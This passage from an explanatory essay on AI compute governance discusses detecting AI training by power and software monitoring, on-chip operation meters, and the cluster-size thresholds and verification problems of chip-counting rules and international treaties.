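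| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Meters inside chips | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but most of its flags could still be wrong if few jobs are AI training. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. The company can avoid most of these errors by first selecting the jobs that use thousands of AI chips. A determined customer might still disguise a large job or split it between companies, which also makes the software less accurate.

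The best record would be a meter inside each chip that counts the operations it performs. This would connect a developer's training total in FLOP to the chips that did the work. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks with up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Nvidia's chips already contain counters that could do some of this counting, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

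Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. If the companies started in January 2027, enough chips would have meters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, so a rule requiring meters could reach fewer chips.

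For the next few years, a better figure will have to come from paperwork, cloud companies' records and inspections. These can classify most large, honest users, who probably account for most of the unknown remainder. They are much less effective at finding a cluster that a government wants to hide.

### Counting chips under an international agreement

An agreement to limit AI development would have to deal with that case, because each government would worry that the other was cheating. Ansari describes several proposals, including an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine chip registries with limits built into the hardware. Nearly all of them rely on mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form secure enough for a treaty.

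They also need a minimum size, below which nobody counts the chips. The table converts such limits into H100s and shows how long a cluster of that size would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The last column roughly indicates what someone could do just below the limit.

| Rule or proposal | Smallest cluster covered (H100s) | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | about 100,000 | 3 days |
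| Warner's data-centre bill | about 20,000 | 15 days |
| Heim's suggested registry | 5,000 | 2 months |
| US remote-access rule, for Chinese customers | about 758 | 13 months |
| EU energy reporting | about 350 | 2.3 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 50 years |

MIRI's November 2025 draft has by far the lowest limit because its purpose is to prevent anyone from building an AI much more capable than people. To keep 100,000 H100s out of the count, someone would have to divide them into 21 groups under Heim's suggestion and 6,250 under MIRI's. The groups would have to work together over ordinary internet links without anyone noticing. The low limit makes cheating far harder, but 16 H100s fill only two standard servers and cost about $540,000 at the launch price, so inspectors would have to deal with many university departments and small companies, which most advocates of compute rules want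 to leave alone.

A higher limit can work if the agreement also counts together all the compute one organisation uses. The November rule takes a similar approach by combining linked data centres. Adding up use this way still depends on knowing who the user is, so even a treaty about chips would need know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

According to Ansari, an agreement needs chips that show when somebody has tampered with them, but the chips don't have to be tamper-proof. Signs of tampering would prompt inspectors to look more closely, as a broken seal does in a nuclear inspection. This is a more realistic standard than tamper-proofing, particularly against governments, which have the money and skill to defeat almost any protection. But signs of tampering are useful only if inspectors can get into the building afterwards, and a government with something to hide might refuse to let them in.

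Proposals that go beyond counting raise the most serious worry about power. If chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, whoever issues the licences can switch off a company, a university or a country's AI services. An international body might use that power more fairly than one government would, or its strongest members might control it. A registry is enough to calculate the governed share, and although it gives its keeper a sensitive list of who has compute, it doesn't let the keeper turn anything off.
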